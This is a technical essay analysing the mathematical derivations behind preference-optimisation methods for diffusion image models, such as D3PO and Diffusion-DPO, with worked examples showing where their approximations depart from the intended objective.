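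The proof then misapplies Chebyshev's inequality. Under the inequality, the probability that a quantity differs from its mean by more than $t$ is at most its variance divided by $t^2$, but the proof divides by $t$. Correcting this while leaving everything else as printed raises the first bound from 0.20 to 0.45. With a $Q^*$ range of 1, every predicted probability lies between 27% and 73%, so an error of up to 0.45 could span nearly that entire range.

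A different bound can still support the idea behind the proposition. The logistic function has a slope of at most one quarter, so the error in the predicted probability is at most a quarter of the error in the gap between returns. For independent normal returns, there is then a 90% chance that the error in the predicted probability is at most 0.18 in the first case and 0.41 in the second. This bound does not depend on the range of $Q^*$, and it shrinks to zero as the variance does.

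The variance describes how much rewards differ among the pictures that could develop from the same noisy image. Yang and colleagues argue that it approaches zero if $Q^*$ can be estimated precisely, but more data can only improve the estimate of this spread, not reduce it. They also argue that more data make the normality assumption easier to satisfy, but returns don't have to be normally distributed, however much data is collected. For example, one of D3PO's tasks is to avoid deformed hands, and if the reward only records whether a hand is deformed, it has two possible values.

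The spread is largest near the start, when almost any picture for the prompt is still possible. It is zero at the last step, because the action there is the finished picture. The approximation is therefore worst at the first step, which is the only step where D3PO's shared starting noise makes the partition functions cancel.

### Crediting every step of the winning path

A person compares only the two finished images, so a label does not show which denoising steps were good. D3PO assumes that every step toward the preferred image is better than the matching step toward the other. Yang and colleagues compare this to game-playing programs that assign a reward of 1 to every move in a won game and −1 to every move in a lost game. Under this assumption, each human choice provides one training example per step.

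D3PO's assumption that every step toward the preferred image is the better step cannot hold in every case. In the example, moving to noisy image 2 is the better first step because every final image it can lead to has reward 2. Yet a final image from noisy image 1 beats one from noisy image 2 in 31% of comparisons. In those comparisons, D3PO marks the move to noisy image 1 as the better step.

*Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection in general form. The quality of a noisy image is the expected reward of everything that could follow from it, and a finished image is only one draw from those possibilities. The paper also shows pairs whose order at an intermediate step conflicts with the order of the final images. It adds an objection from earlier work that early steps settle the layout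 and later ones the textures, so if a person chose an image for its composition, the label carries little information about the steps that added detail. *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats the assumption as already disproved.

However, labels that are sometimes wrong can still be useful on average. In the example, 69% of the comparisons favour the better first step, so the network would learn the right order from enough of them. The game-playing programs rely on the same averaging. But a noisy image almost never recurs, so the averaging depends on how well the network generalises from one noisy image to similar ones.

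Ren and colleagues' second objection concerns the direction of each update. When both candidates come from the same noisy image, the update moves the centre of the next step's Gaussian from the loser towards the winner. When they come from different noisy images, an extra term appears that, by their account, points towards the loser. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the extra term only prevents a step from being credited for the position it started in. The sampler makes each new noisy image by adding random noise to the centre that the network computed. For freshly generated pairs, the extra term subtracts the difference between the two centres, which leaves the winner's random noise minus the loser's. The update for a shared starting image reduces to the same expression.

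Their remedy, called TailorPO, draws two candidates from the same noisy image at every trained step. The network predicts the finished picture from each candidate, and a reward model scores the predictions to rank them. The better candidate becomes the input to the next step. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences* (2024) presents a step-by-step method called SPO, which also draws its candidates from a shared noisy image. SPO picks the best and worst with a preference model designed for intermediate steps, continues from a random candidate, and skips ranking at steps where the image is still very noisy. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the diffusion model itself to score noisy images.

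Sharing the input solves the partition-function problem at every step. But these methods must then score intermediate images, so they bring back the reward model that D3PO was designed to avoid.

TailorPO's ablation suggests that the shared input matters more than the corrected labels. Ranking by step reward alone raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's aesthetic score from 5.79 to 6.40, and adding the shared input raised it to 6.69. D3PO, which takes its labels from the final image, reached 6.46 in the same paper's main comparison, so corrected labels alone brought no visible improvement over it. The ablation used one random seed and the main comparison averaged three runs, so small differences between them mean little.

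The reliability of the ranking depends on the accuracy of the estimate, which Ren and colleagues checked against the average score of 100 completed images. For the untrained model and the aesthetic scorer, the average relative error was 5.5% at step 12 of 20, counting down to the finished image, and 0.5% at step 1. For file compressibility, the errors at those steps were 23% and 0.7%. They trained at steps 20, 16, 12, 8 and 4 but did not test the estimate at steps 20 and 16, where the picture is least settled. They argue that small errors do not change the order of two candidates, but they could if the candidates are very close in score, as two continuations of the same noisy image may be.

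Wu, Huang and colleagues object that the predicted picture's score reflects the whole path so far, and they propose ranking candidates by how much the latest step changed that score. This difference is the right quantity when two steps begin from different noisy images, because it estimates the advantage. But their method draws both candidates from the same noisy image, so subtracting that image's score lowers both scores equally and doesn't change the ranking. Their printed formula instead subtracts the score one step later, which their argument does not justify. Their method reached an aesthetic score of 7.28, compared with 6.96 for the strongest TailorPO variant, but their theory does not explain the improvement.

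Wu, Huang and colleagues also observed that the probability of the losing steps kept rising during D3PO training with each of three reward signals. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser. They add a penalty to prevent the increase, but the penalty has the wrong sign in the printed loss and would encourage it.

### Adding up the whole path

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, supply the argument that D3PO lacks. They work out DPO for language models that choose one word at a time, and extend the result to diffusion models in an appendix. Their action value includes the KL penalties still to come as well as the reward. When the whole reward falls on the last step, the value of a noisy image becomes

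$$V(x_t) = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_t,c)}\Big[\exp\!\big(r(c,x_0)/\beta\big)\Big].$$

This is an average over all the pictures that the reference model could make from $x_t$, with extra weight on the good ones. For a finished picture it is simply the reward. The best policy's log-ratio at each step is the change in value:

$$\beta\log\frac{p^*(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)} = V(x_{t-1}) - V(x_t).$$

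When these log-ratios are added along a path, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything between the two ends cancels, which mathematicians call telescoping:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{p^*(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)} = r(c,x_0) - V(x_T).$$

Two paths that start from the same noise have the same $V(x_T)$, so the difference between their sums equals their difference in reward. The table shows the log-ratios for the four pictures in the example, rounded to two decimals.

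| Picture | First step | Last step | Sum | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | −0.32 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 2 |
| 1b | −0.32 | −1.43 | −1.76 | 0 |
| 2a | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 2 |
| 2b | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 2 |

Pictures 1a and 2a have equal rewards and equal sums, but their terms differ at individual steps. The term for 2a is 0.57 higher at the first step and 0.57 lower at the last. A loss on the sum therefore gives the right reward gap of zero, while a loss that matches the gap at each step is wrong at both of these steps. In every row, the sum equals the reward minus 1.76, the value of the starting noise.

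This requires the complete path. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) includes the values of the first and last states in its relation between reward and policy. These terms don't affect the comparison when both paths start in the same state and end in finished outputs. D3PO also derives its loss for later steps from segments that begin partway through the path, where the two noisy images differ. Even adding up all the log-ratios in such a segment would leave the difference between the values of those two starting images.

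The resulting loss puts the sum inside the logistic function:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{path}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}\right)\right)\right].$$

The original proof then applies to paths instead of images. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same equivalence by multiplying the best policies at each state along a path. The values cancel, and the product is proportional to the best distribution over whole paths.

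Comparisons of whole paths cannot show how much each step contributed to the reward. Adding any amount to the reward for entering a noisy image and subtracting the same amount from the reward for leaving it changes no path's total. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues treat step rewards that differ only in this way as equivalent, and prove that each equivalence class contains one that a policy's log-ratios can express. This extends the earlier result that choices determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt.

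Training on whole outputs may still teach a model which parts mattered. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues trained a language model on preferences between complete summaries, then looked at the log-ratio for each word, which is the model's implicit reward for that word. In one summary they had changed a salary offer from 38,000 to 250,000 dollars, and the false figure stood out in the log-ratios. They show only a few such examples and call the evidence qualitative.

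In the extension to diffusion models, the starting state is the prompt alone, so the choice of noise counts as the first action, and the best policy would favour noise that leads to good pictures. An ordinary sampler cannot do this because it draws the noise from a fixed Gaussian. With a fixed Gaussian, the values cancel exactly only if both paths begin from the same noise, as they do in D3PO. The best policy then reweights the pictures reachable from each starting noise separately. Averaged over starting noises, the result may differ slightly from the closed form for whole images.

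Denoising otherwise suits the argument well, because a diffusion model has no environment that responds to it and its two paths have the same number of steps. Shi, Yuan and colleagues conclude that no loss can optimise the objective exactly in general for language agents, whose environment responds to their actions. They also have to adjust for paths of different lengths.

The remaining approximation is that the best next step follows a Gaussian with the same spread as the reference model's. The distribution of that step is the reference Gaussian multiplied by $\exp(V/\beta)$, which is a Gaussian of the same spread only if $V$ is close to linear over the distance one step covers. This is more plausible for many small steps than for the 20 that D3PO uses.

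### How far D3PO departs from the path loss

Write $\Delta_t$ for the expression inside the logistic function in D3PO's loss for step $t$. The path loss and the sum of D3PO's step losses then have the gradients

$$-\Big(1-\sigma\big(\textstyle\sum_s \Delta_s\big)\Big)\sum_t\nabla\Delta_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\sum_t\big(1-\sigma(\Delta_t)\big)\nabla\Delta_t.$$

D3PO's update and the update from the correct loss differ only in their weights. At the start of training, the model equals the reference model, so every $\Delta_t$ is zero and all the weights are one half. D3PO's first update, taken over all steps together, therefore points in the same direction as the update from the correct loss, despite the errors in D3PO's derivation.

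The two losses differ more as training continues. If each of 20 steps has reached a gap of 0.1, the whole path has a gap of 2, which corresponds to an 88% preference, and the path loss has a weight of 0.12. D3PO's weight is still 0.48 at every step, because it computes each step's loss from that step alone. If people choose the winner 88% of the time, 2 is the right gap, and the path loss stops widening it on average over repeated judgments, while D3PO continues to widen it.

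The two methods also produce different final policies. In the four-picture example, with pairs from the reference model, unlimited data and freely adjustable probabilities, minimizing the path loss gives pictures 1a, 2a and 2b a probability of 32% each and 1b 4%. Minimizing D3PO's losses gives 1a 28%, 1b 3%, and 2a and 2b 35% each. D3PO nearly preserves the order of the rewards, but it makes 2a about a fifth more likely than 1a even though their rewards are equal.

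D3PO's experiments with human labels also depart from the theory by using the model trained in each epoch as the reference model for the next, so the KL penalty never pulls the generator back towards the original. If every epoch reached its optimum for the same reward, ten epochs would have the same effect as one epoch with $\beta$ divided by ten.

Yang and colleagues' proof therefore does not establish their claim that D3PO acts as the optimal reward model. Per-step DPO is exact when both candidates come from the same noisy image and the labels reflect each candidate's value, including the penalties from later steps. When the labels compare finished images, the path loss is equivalent to two-stage training under the same conditions as the original proof. D3PO approximates the path loss, most accurately early in training.

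The path loss can also use less memory than Yang and colleagues feared. A program can first compute the sum over the path without storing gradients, then go through the steps again one at a time, giving each the same weight. This takes extra computation but needs memory for only one step at a time.

The need for recorded paths is harder to meet. D3PO generates its own images during training and can save every noisy intermediate image. A dataset such as Pick-a-Pic contains only the finished images. Lai and colleagues note that a loss on paths then has to average over the unrecorded intermediate images.

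## Replacing an image's probability with denoising errors

Diffusion-DPO (Wallace, Dang and colleagues, 2024) applies the original DPO proof to whole denoising paths, but its training datasets contain only finished pictures, so it fills in the missing paths by adding noise to the pictures. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) restates the derivation in full. If the model can represent any distribution over paths, the policy that matches people's choices minimises the loss until the derivation applies Jensen's inequality, which moves an average outside the loss. After that step, the minimiser can be a different policy.

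### A reward for the whole path

Diffusion-DPO gives a reward $R$ to the complete path. The reward of a picture is then the average over the paths by which the model could have produced it:

$$r(c,x_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x_{1:T}\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_0,c)}\big[R(c,x_{0:T})\big].$$

People see only the finished picture, so it is natural to give every path to that picture the same reward, which makes the definition exact. If $R$ differed between paths, a picture's reward would change during training even though the picture did not, because the model being trained determines which paths are averaged.

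The penalty changes too. In place of the KL divergence between two distributions over pictures, Diffusion-DPO uses the divergence between two distributions over paths, which Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, describe as an upper bound on the original penalty. The difference between the two is an average of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0,c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{1:T}\mid x_0,c)\big)$$

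over the model's pictures. It is the cost of reaching the same picture by different routes from those of the reference model.

This bound does not change the optimal distribution over images if the model can represent any distribution over paths. The best model multiplies the reference probability of each path by $\exp(r(c,x_0)/\beta)$ and divides by the partition function $Z(c)$. All paths to an image get the same factor, so summing over them gives the closed form for whole images, and the bound adds no extra penalty. $Z(c)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between winner and loser, whereas D3PO's partition function depended on the noisy image and did not cancel.

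A real diffusion model cannot represent every distribution over paths, because its starting noise and its steps are both Gaussian. The Gaussian restriction on the starting noise matters little when the sampler adds fresh noise over many steps, because the starting noise then has almost no influence on the final image. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise completely determines the image, and the model cannot represent the ideal path distribution.

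### An average over unseen paths

Solving the closed form for the reward and putting the model in training where the optimum stood gives a loss on the pair:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_{0:T}\mid c)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_{0:T}\mid c)}\right]\right).$$

The loss averages the log-ratio over the paths by which the model could have produced each picture. At the optimum, the log-ratio is $r/\beta - \log Z$ on every path to a picture, so averaging doesn't change it and the substitution is exact. The optimum therefore minimises this loss if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

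Away from the optimum, the average exceeds the log-ratio of the image itself by the divergence between the two models' routes to that image, the same quantity by which the two penalties differ. A model can therefore widen the gap between winner and loser by changing how it reaches an image without changing how often it generates it. The right policy minimises the loss, but other policies do too.

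The loss also cannot be computed directly. It requires sampling a path that ends in a given image, which means running the generator in reverse, and there is no exact way to do that with a diffusion model when each step includes random noise.

### Jensen's inequality

The log-ratio of a path is the sum of the log-ratios of its $T$ steps, which is $T$ times their average. Write $\ell_t$ for the log-ratio of a single step. The loss above applies $-\log\sigma$ to an average over steps and paths. This function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its value at an average is never more than the average of its values:

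$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta T\,\mathbb{E}[\ell^w_t-\ell^l_t]\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta T(\ell^w_t-\ell^l_t)\big)\big].$$

The right-hand side needs only one randomly chosen step at a time, which makes training practical. It is D3PO's loss with $\beta$ multiplied by $T$. This factor is an improvement because each step is now used to represent the whole path. When the steps contribute equally, the updates shrink at the right time, unlike D3PO's.

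The bound is tight only when the quantity inside the loss is the same for every draw. Suppose it is 6 at one step and −4 at another. The loss at their average, 1, is 0.31, but the average of the two losses is 2.01. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, present the left-hand side as the ideal Diffusion-DPO objective and say that its inner average is estimated in practice by sampling steps and noise. Because the loss is curved, putting a sampled estimate inside it gives a biased result, and the bias is the gap in Jensen's inequality.

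A policy that minimises an upper bound on a loss does not always minimise the loss itself. The four-picture example used for D3PO, in which noisy images 1 and 2 each lead to two pictures, shows this. Each picture has only one path, so there is no choice of which paths to average over, and any error comes from the bound. The table gives the policies that minimise each loss, assuming unlimited pairs from the reference model and freely adjustable step probabilities.

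| Picture | Reward | Path loss | Bound on the path loss | D3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 2 | 32% | 30% | 28% |
| 1b | 0 | 4% | 10% | 3% |
| 2a | 2 | 32% | 30% | 35% |
| 2b | 2 | 32% | 30% | 35% |

Unlike D3PO, the bound treats the three good pictures almost equally, but it leaves the bad picture more than twice as likely as it should be. The implicit reward gap between 1a and 1b is 1.1 instead of 2. These two pictures share their first step, so their margin there is zero for any model. To average 2 over both steps, the margin at the last step would have to be 4. But the bound compares each step separately with people's 88% preference, which corresponds to a margin of 2, so the last step's margin stays far below 4.

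Developers could shrink this error by averaging several steps and noise draws before applying the logistic function, though this takes more computation per pair. The inequality is useful in one respect as it stands, because lowering the right-hand side to some value guarantees that the left-hand side is no higher.

### Forward noise in place of the model's own paths

Diffusion-DPO makes its noisy images by adding Gaussian noise to the finished picture, as in ordinary training. Liu and colleagues identify this as the main difference from D3PO, which takes its noisy images from the generator's own denoising.

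This is an approximation, and it can err in either direction. Kim and colleagues make it before applying Jensen's inequality, and Li, Xu and colleagues make it afterwards, but both arrive at the same formula. Either way, the final loss is an upper bound only on the version of the loss that uses forward noise, not on the loss over the model's own paths.

When paths are drawn from the forward noising process, their average log-ratio becomes the difference between two lower bounds on the logarithm of the picture's probability, one for the trained model and one for the reference model. This difference equals the picture's true log-ratio only if both bounds are equally loose; otherwise it can be too high or too low. Each bound's looseness depends on how far that model's own paths to the picture differ from the forward process.

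A model can minimize the averaged loss without changing how often it draws each picture. In a small example, a reference model draws pictures A and B equally often, each through noisy image 1 or noisy image 2 with equal probability, and the forward process turns each picture into either noisy image equally often. People prefer A in two thirds of judgments, so with $\beta = 1$ the correct policy draws A twice as often as B. Another model still draws both equally often, but reaches B through noisy image 1 in 93% of cases. Its average log-ratio along the forward paths is 0 for A and −0.69 for B. This gap corresponds exactly to a two-thirds preference, so the averaged loss is at its minimum. The model reached that minimum by getting worse at denoising B along the forward paths, while still drawing B as often as before.

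The correct policy also minimises the averaged loss with forward noise, because its log-ratio is the same on every path to a given picture. However, the substitution does not guarantee that training will find this policy.

The error may be small at first, because pretraining makes the model's denoising steps match those of the forward process, as Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Alignment for Diffusion Model via Explicit Denoised Distribution Estimation*. That argument applies to the pretrained model on pictures like those it learned from. But preference training changes the model, and the comparisons often show pictures from other generators. According to Li, Xu and colleagues, the pictures in the second version of Pick-a-Pic come from an early Stable Diffusion XL and from Dreamlike, a modified Stable Diffusion 1.5, yet researchers use them to train the ordinary Stable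 Diffusion 1.5.

### The loss in squared errors

Given the finished picture and its noisy version $x_t$, the forward process gives an exact Gaussian for the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$. The derivation keeps the average log-ratio over this Gaussian inside the logistic function because the average has a simple formula. It equals the reference model's KL divergence from this Gaussian minus the trained model's. For two Gaussians with the same spread, the KL divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their centres, and that distance is proportional to the error in the estimated noise.

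*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) presents this last step as approximating the step probabilities with standard diffusion losses. With equal spreads it is in fact exact, provided that each step keeps its proper weight,

$$\omega_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lambda_{t-1}}{\lambda_t} - 1\right),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the signal-to-noise ratio at step $t$. The approximation comes when developers replace these weights with a constant. In the noise schedule of the original 1,000-step design, $\omega_t$ is about 0.60 at the second-to-last denoising step and 0.0055 halfway through, so a constant weight greatly reduces the influence of the last steps. The sum of the errors then no longer equals the difference between two bounds on log-probability, and the implicit reward loses its exact meaning even before one asks about the bounds.

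With $e_\theta$ for the trained model's squared denoising error on a noisy image and $e_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model's error on the same noisy image, the final loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-B\big[(e^w_\theta - e^w_{\mathrm{ref}}) - (e^l_\theta - e^l_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\Big)\Big].$$

The scale $B$ combines $\beta$, the number of steps and the weight. Each pair requires four error calculations, one for each of the two noisy images under each of the two models.

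Suppose $B$ is 2,000 and the reference model's error, averaged over the components of the image, is 0.100 on both pictures. After some training, the error has fallen to 0.099 on the winner and risen to 0.102 on the loser. The expression in square brackets is $-0.001 - 0.002 = -0.003$, so the margin is 6 and the loss is 0.0025, down from 0.69 at the start. A margin of −6 would give a loss of 6.00.

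Changes of 1% and 2% in the errors are therefore enough to make the loss almost vanish. A margin of 6 corresponds to a predicted preference of 99.8%, and the pair now affects the weights about a two-hundredth as much as it did at first. If people actually chose the winner 73% of the time, the right margin would be 1, which corresponds to a difference in errors of only 0.0005. Two thirds of the margin in this example comes from denoising the loser worse, and the margin would be the same if both errors rose, the winner's to 0.101 and the loser's to 0.104.

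Li, Xu and colleagues' sample code adds the same noise to both pictures, while the formulas draw noise separately for each. The code was written for their own method but uses the same four errors. Sharing the noise doesn't change the inner average, because an average of differences depends only on the two separate averages. It does change the upper bound, which becomes tighter if the errors on the two pictures rise and fall together.

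Replacing the image penalty with the path penalty leaves the best distribution over images unchanged, and the resulting policy minimises the averaged loss whichever paths are averaged, but both results are guaranteed only for an unrestricted model. The loss that developers actually minimise has no such guarantee even then. In the four-picture example, the probabilities were freely adjustable and the data unlimited, yet the bound still moved the minimum. Diffusion-DPO's minimiser therefore encodes the human reward only approximately, and the derivation puts no limit on the error.

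### Recovering the path by inversion

Several later methods try to replace the random forward noise with the path the model would have taken. They use a deterministic sampler called DDIM, which adds no fresh noise, so each starting noise leads to exactly one picture. Running the sampler in reverse, called inversion, approximately recovers the starting noise from a picture.

*Inversion-DPO* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to winners and losers. Going from $x_{t-1}$ to $x_t$ requires the noise estimate at $x_t$, which is not yet known, so they use the estimate at $x_{t-1}$. This assumes that the two estimates are nearly equal, which is true when the steps are small. Their results were better with 80 inversion steps than with 20, which fits the assumption.

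They say that their method computes each term in the objective exactly, but the derivation mixes two incompatible settings. The path is the model's own only if the sampler is deterministic. In that case each step has a single possible outcome, and the ratio of two models' step probabilities is zero or infinite wherever they disagree. To get a finite ratio, Li, Liu and colleagues restore some random spread while keeping the deterministic path. The path's log-ratio then becomes proportional to

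$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t)\big\|^2,$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the two models' noise estimates.

This sum grows whenever the trained model departs from the reference model, whether the change is for better or worse. Its gradient is zero while the two models are identical, so a loss made only of such sums would give no direction to the first update. The diagram of the training procedure takes the paths from the reference model, but the derivation takes them from the trained model. With the reference model's paths, the same algebra reverses the sign. The method evidently trains, but the printed derivation does not show how.

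In *InPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat the generator as a one-step model that goes from any noisy image directly to a finished picture. They assign the reward to a pair, the picture and one noisy image, which avoids sums over long paths. For each picture, they look for noise that satisfies a consistency condition: after the noise is added, the model's estimate of it should equal the noise added. They find this noise approximately by inversion. They call Diffusion-DPO's independent random noise "a rough approximation" of the right noise within this framework.

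Their derivation still bounds the image penalty by a joint one and uses Jensen's inequality. It also assumes that noisy images are equally common under the trained model and the reference model. It uses a single Gaussian to describe the jump from a noisy image to a picture, which is a poor fit when the noise is heavy and several quite different pictures are possible. The method gets closer to the model's own noisy images but describes more crudely how they become pictures.

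### Estimating the probability of the finished picture

Shi, Wang and colleagues aim at the picture's probability itself. Their method, denoised distribution estimation (DDE), picks a training step $t$ and splits the path there. For the noisier part, they replace the model's steps with forward-process steps, each multiplied by a correction factor. For the cleaner part, they replace all the remaining steps with one DDIM jump to the finished picture. The result is

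$$p_\theta(x_0) \approx \exp\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T-1} r_k\Big)\;\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim q(x_t\mid x_0)}\big[p_\theta(x_0\mid x_t)\big],$$

where $q$ is the forward process and $r_k$ estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the model's step and the forward one.

The true ratio depends on the particular noisy images, but Shi, Wang and colleagues treat it as a constant for each step, updated as a running average. They concede that the single jump "might lack accuracy", but argue that only the relative difference between winner and loser matters for preference training. That would be right if the error were the same for both, but nothing in the argument ensures this, and the jump is least accurate where the noise is heaviest. The formula also has the average inside the probability, whereas the loss samples one noisy image at a time and takes the average outside the logistic function.

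No gradient passes through the corrections, so they only change how strongly each pair counts. Near the end of denoising, many corrections have accumulated and push the logistic function towards its flat region. Near the start, the jump has the same effect because it magnifies small differences between the models. DDE therefore concentrates on the middle of the path. This may help training, but the emphasis comes from where the estimates saturate the loss, not from evidence about which steps affected people's choices.

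### Matching a score instead of a path

Zhu, Xiao and Honavar, in *DSPO*, object that Diffusion-DPO's upper-bounded loss may limit its performance, and they return to the way diffusion models learn in the first place. The score of a noisy image is the direction in which its log-probability rises fastest. It equals the expected noise with the sign reversed and rescaled, so a network that estimates noise also estimates scores. DSPO treats human preference as an extra condition $y$, and Bayes' rule gives

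$$\nabla\log p(x_t\mid c,y) = \nabla\log p(x_t\mid c) + \nabla\log p(y\mid x_t,c).$$

Training moves the network's score on winning images towards this target, with a factor $\gamma$ on the preference term. DSPO needs neither an average over paths nor Jensen's inequality, but it assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds between noisy images, a per-step assumption similar to D3PO's. It takes the rewards of these noisy images from Diffusion-DPO's implicit reward, so it still relies on the forward-process approximation. At the first update, the trained and reference models match, so the preference term is zero and the update is ordinary denoising training on the winning images alone.

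The target also differs from the KL-penalised optimum that two-stage training aims for. Conditioning on a win multiplies an image's probability by its chance of winning, raised to the power $\gamma$, while the KL-penalised optimum multiplies it by the exponential of the reward. Take two pictures with rewards of 2 and 4, both compared with a loser of reward 0. Their chances of winning are 88% and 98%, so with $\gamma = 1$ conditioning raises the better picture's probability relative to the other's by a factor of 1.1. With $\beta = 1$, the KL-penalised optimum raises it by a factor of 7.4. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) reports DSPO's result that its direction of optimisation agrees with that of two-stage training under specific choices of the weights. This agreement in direction does not make the two optima equal in general.

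### Reversing the divergence

Li, Xu and colleagues keep Diffusion-DPO's ideal optimum but change what the network learns when it cannot reach that optimum. They show that the path loss, extended from pairs to an unlimited number of samples from the reference model, minimises a forward KL divergence, the average log-ratio of the ideal distribution to the model's over samples from the ideal one. This penalises a model heavily for missing anything the ideal distribution produces, so a limited network covers all the good regions and some poor ones in between. Their method, DMPO, minimises the reverse divergence, which averages over the model's own samples. This penalises the model for producing what the ideal distribution rarely produces, so a limited network concentrates on the main group of good pictures.

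Both divergences are zero only when the model equals the ideal distribution, so an unrestricted model has the same optimum either way. This guarantee concerns the version with many samples and known rewards. For actual pairs, DMPO replaces the reward with a fixed target: the winner should win with probability $1-\alpha$, and $\alpha$ is 0.01 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. If $s = \sigma(u)$ is the winning chance that the model predicts from a margin $u$, the loss is

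$$f(u) = s\log\frac{s}{1-\alpha} + (1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{\alpha}.$$

A single verdict now has a finite best margin, $\log 99$ or about 4.6, whereas the DPO loss would widen the margin without limit. But the loss no longer recovers the Bradley-Terry reward from repeated verdicts. If a share $P$ of people choose the first picture, the average of $f$ is lowest at a margin of $(2P-1)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$. Suppose three pictures have true rewards spaced 1 apart. For each gap of 1, $P$ is 73% and the best margin is 2.12. For the gap of 2 between the first and last pictures, the best margin is 3.50, but the two smaller margins add up to about 4.25, so no single set of rewards can match all three. The averaged loss of Diffusion-DPO, before Jensen's inequality, would recover the true gaps of 1 and 2.

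DMPO also relies on both of Diffusion-DPO's approximations. Its function $f$ is convex only over a certain range, so applying Jensen's inequality also requires assuming that margins stay within that range. Li, Xu and colleagues prove that the range includes the best margin for a single verdict, but the margin at an individual noisy step can fall outside it. They also prove that DMPO's gradient points in the same direction as the reinforcement-learning objective's, again for many samples from the reference model and only when $\beta$ is 1. Their experiments use scales of 100 to 6,000 that include the number of steps and the weights, so it is unclear how close $\beta$ is to 1 in training.

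### Contrasting two denoising models

Kim and colleagues attribute the problem to the training targets. Diffusion-DPO trains the network towards the random noise added to the winner and away from the random noise added to the loser, and neither target comes from a model's own denoising. Their method, DDSPO, keeps the form of the loss but takes its targets from two denoising models, one representing preferred behaviour and the other its opposite. They describe Diffusion-DPO as the special case in which the forward process supplies both targets.

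The version that uses human data fine-tunes one copy of the generator on winning pictures and another on losing ones, then uses the copies' noise estimates as targets. The first copy's estimate is an average over all the winning pictures that could have led to the noisy image, so it is steadier than a single draw of noise. But it is also less closely tied to the picture that someone judged, so the label for that picture is in effect applied to a group of pictures.

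The change affects only the targets. DDSPO still makes its noisy images by adding noise to finished pictures, and its derivation still uses Jensen's inequality. The derivation also defines a reward for each denoising step. The partition function then depends on the noisy image and does not cancel, but DDSPO writes it as if it depended on the prompt alone. D3PO's proof has the same problem.

A second version of DDSPO uses no human comparisons. The reference model supplies both targets, one from the original prompt and one from a damaged prompt, for example with 40% to 70% of its words removed. The network learns to stay close to the reference model's output for the original prompt and move away from its output for the damaged one. Any reward in this training reflects the difference between the two prompts, so it can match human preferences only to the extent that people dislike what the damaged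 prompt produces.

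## Where the equivalence fails even with unlimited data

Diffusion-DPO needs its approximations because an image's probability is hard to compute. Critics argue that DPO could still go wrong even if that probability were easy to compute, people chose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model says, and every pair received unlimited judgments. They give a counterexample to DPO's equivalence with two-stage training, in which the model is too limited to express the reward. Their arguments about the reference model and implicit rewards are mostly objections to a goal that the two methods share.

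### A policy that cannot express the reward

The original proof assumes that the generator can represent the optimal policy. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does when it can't, a case known as misspecification. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of implicit rewards that the model can express, $P_{x,x'}$ the true chance that a person prefers $x$ to $x'$, and $n_{x,x'}$ the number of times people compared the two. Minimising the DPO loss then gives

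$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \sum_{x,x'} n_{x,x'}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(P_{x,x'}\ \Big\|\ \sigma\big(r(x)-r(x')\big)\Big).$$

DPO picks the expressible reward closest to the true one, weighting each pair by how often people compared it. These weights determine which errors the model makes, unless the true reward is expressible, in which case the distance is zero.

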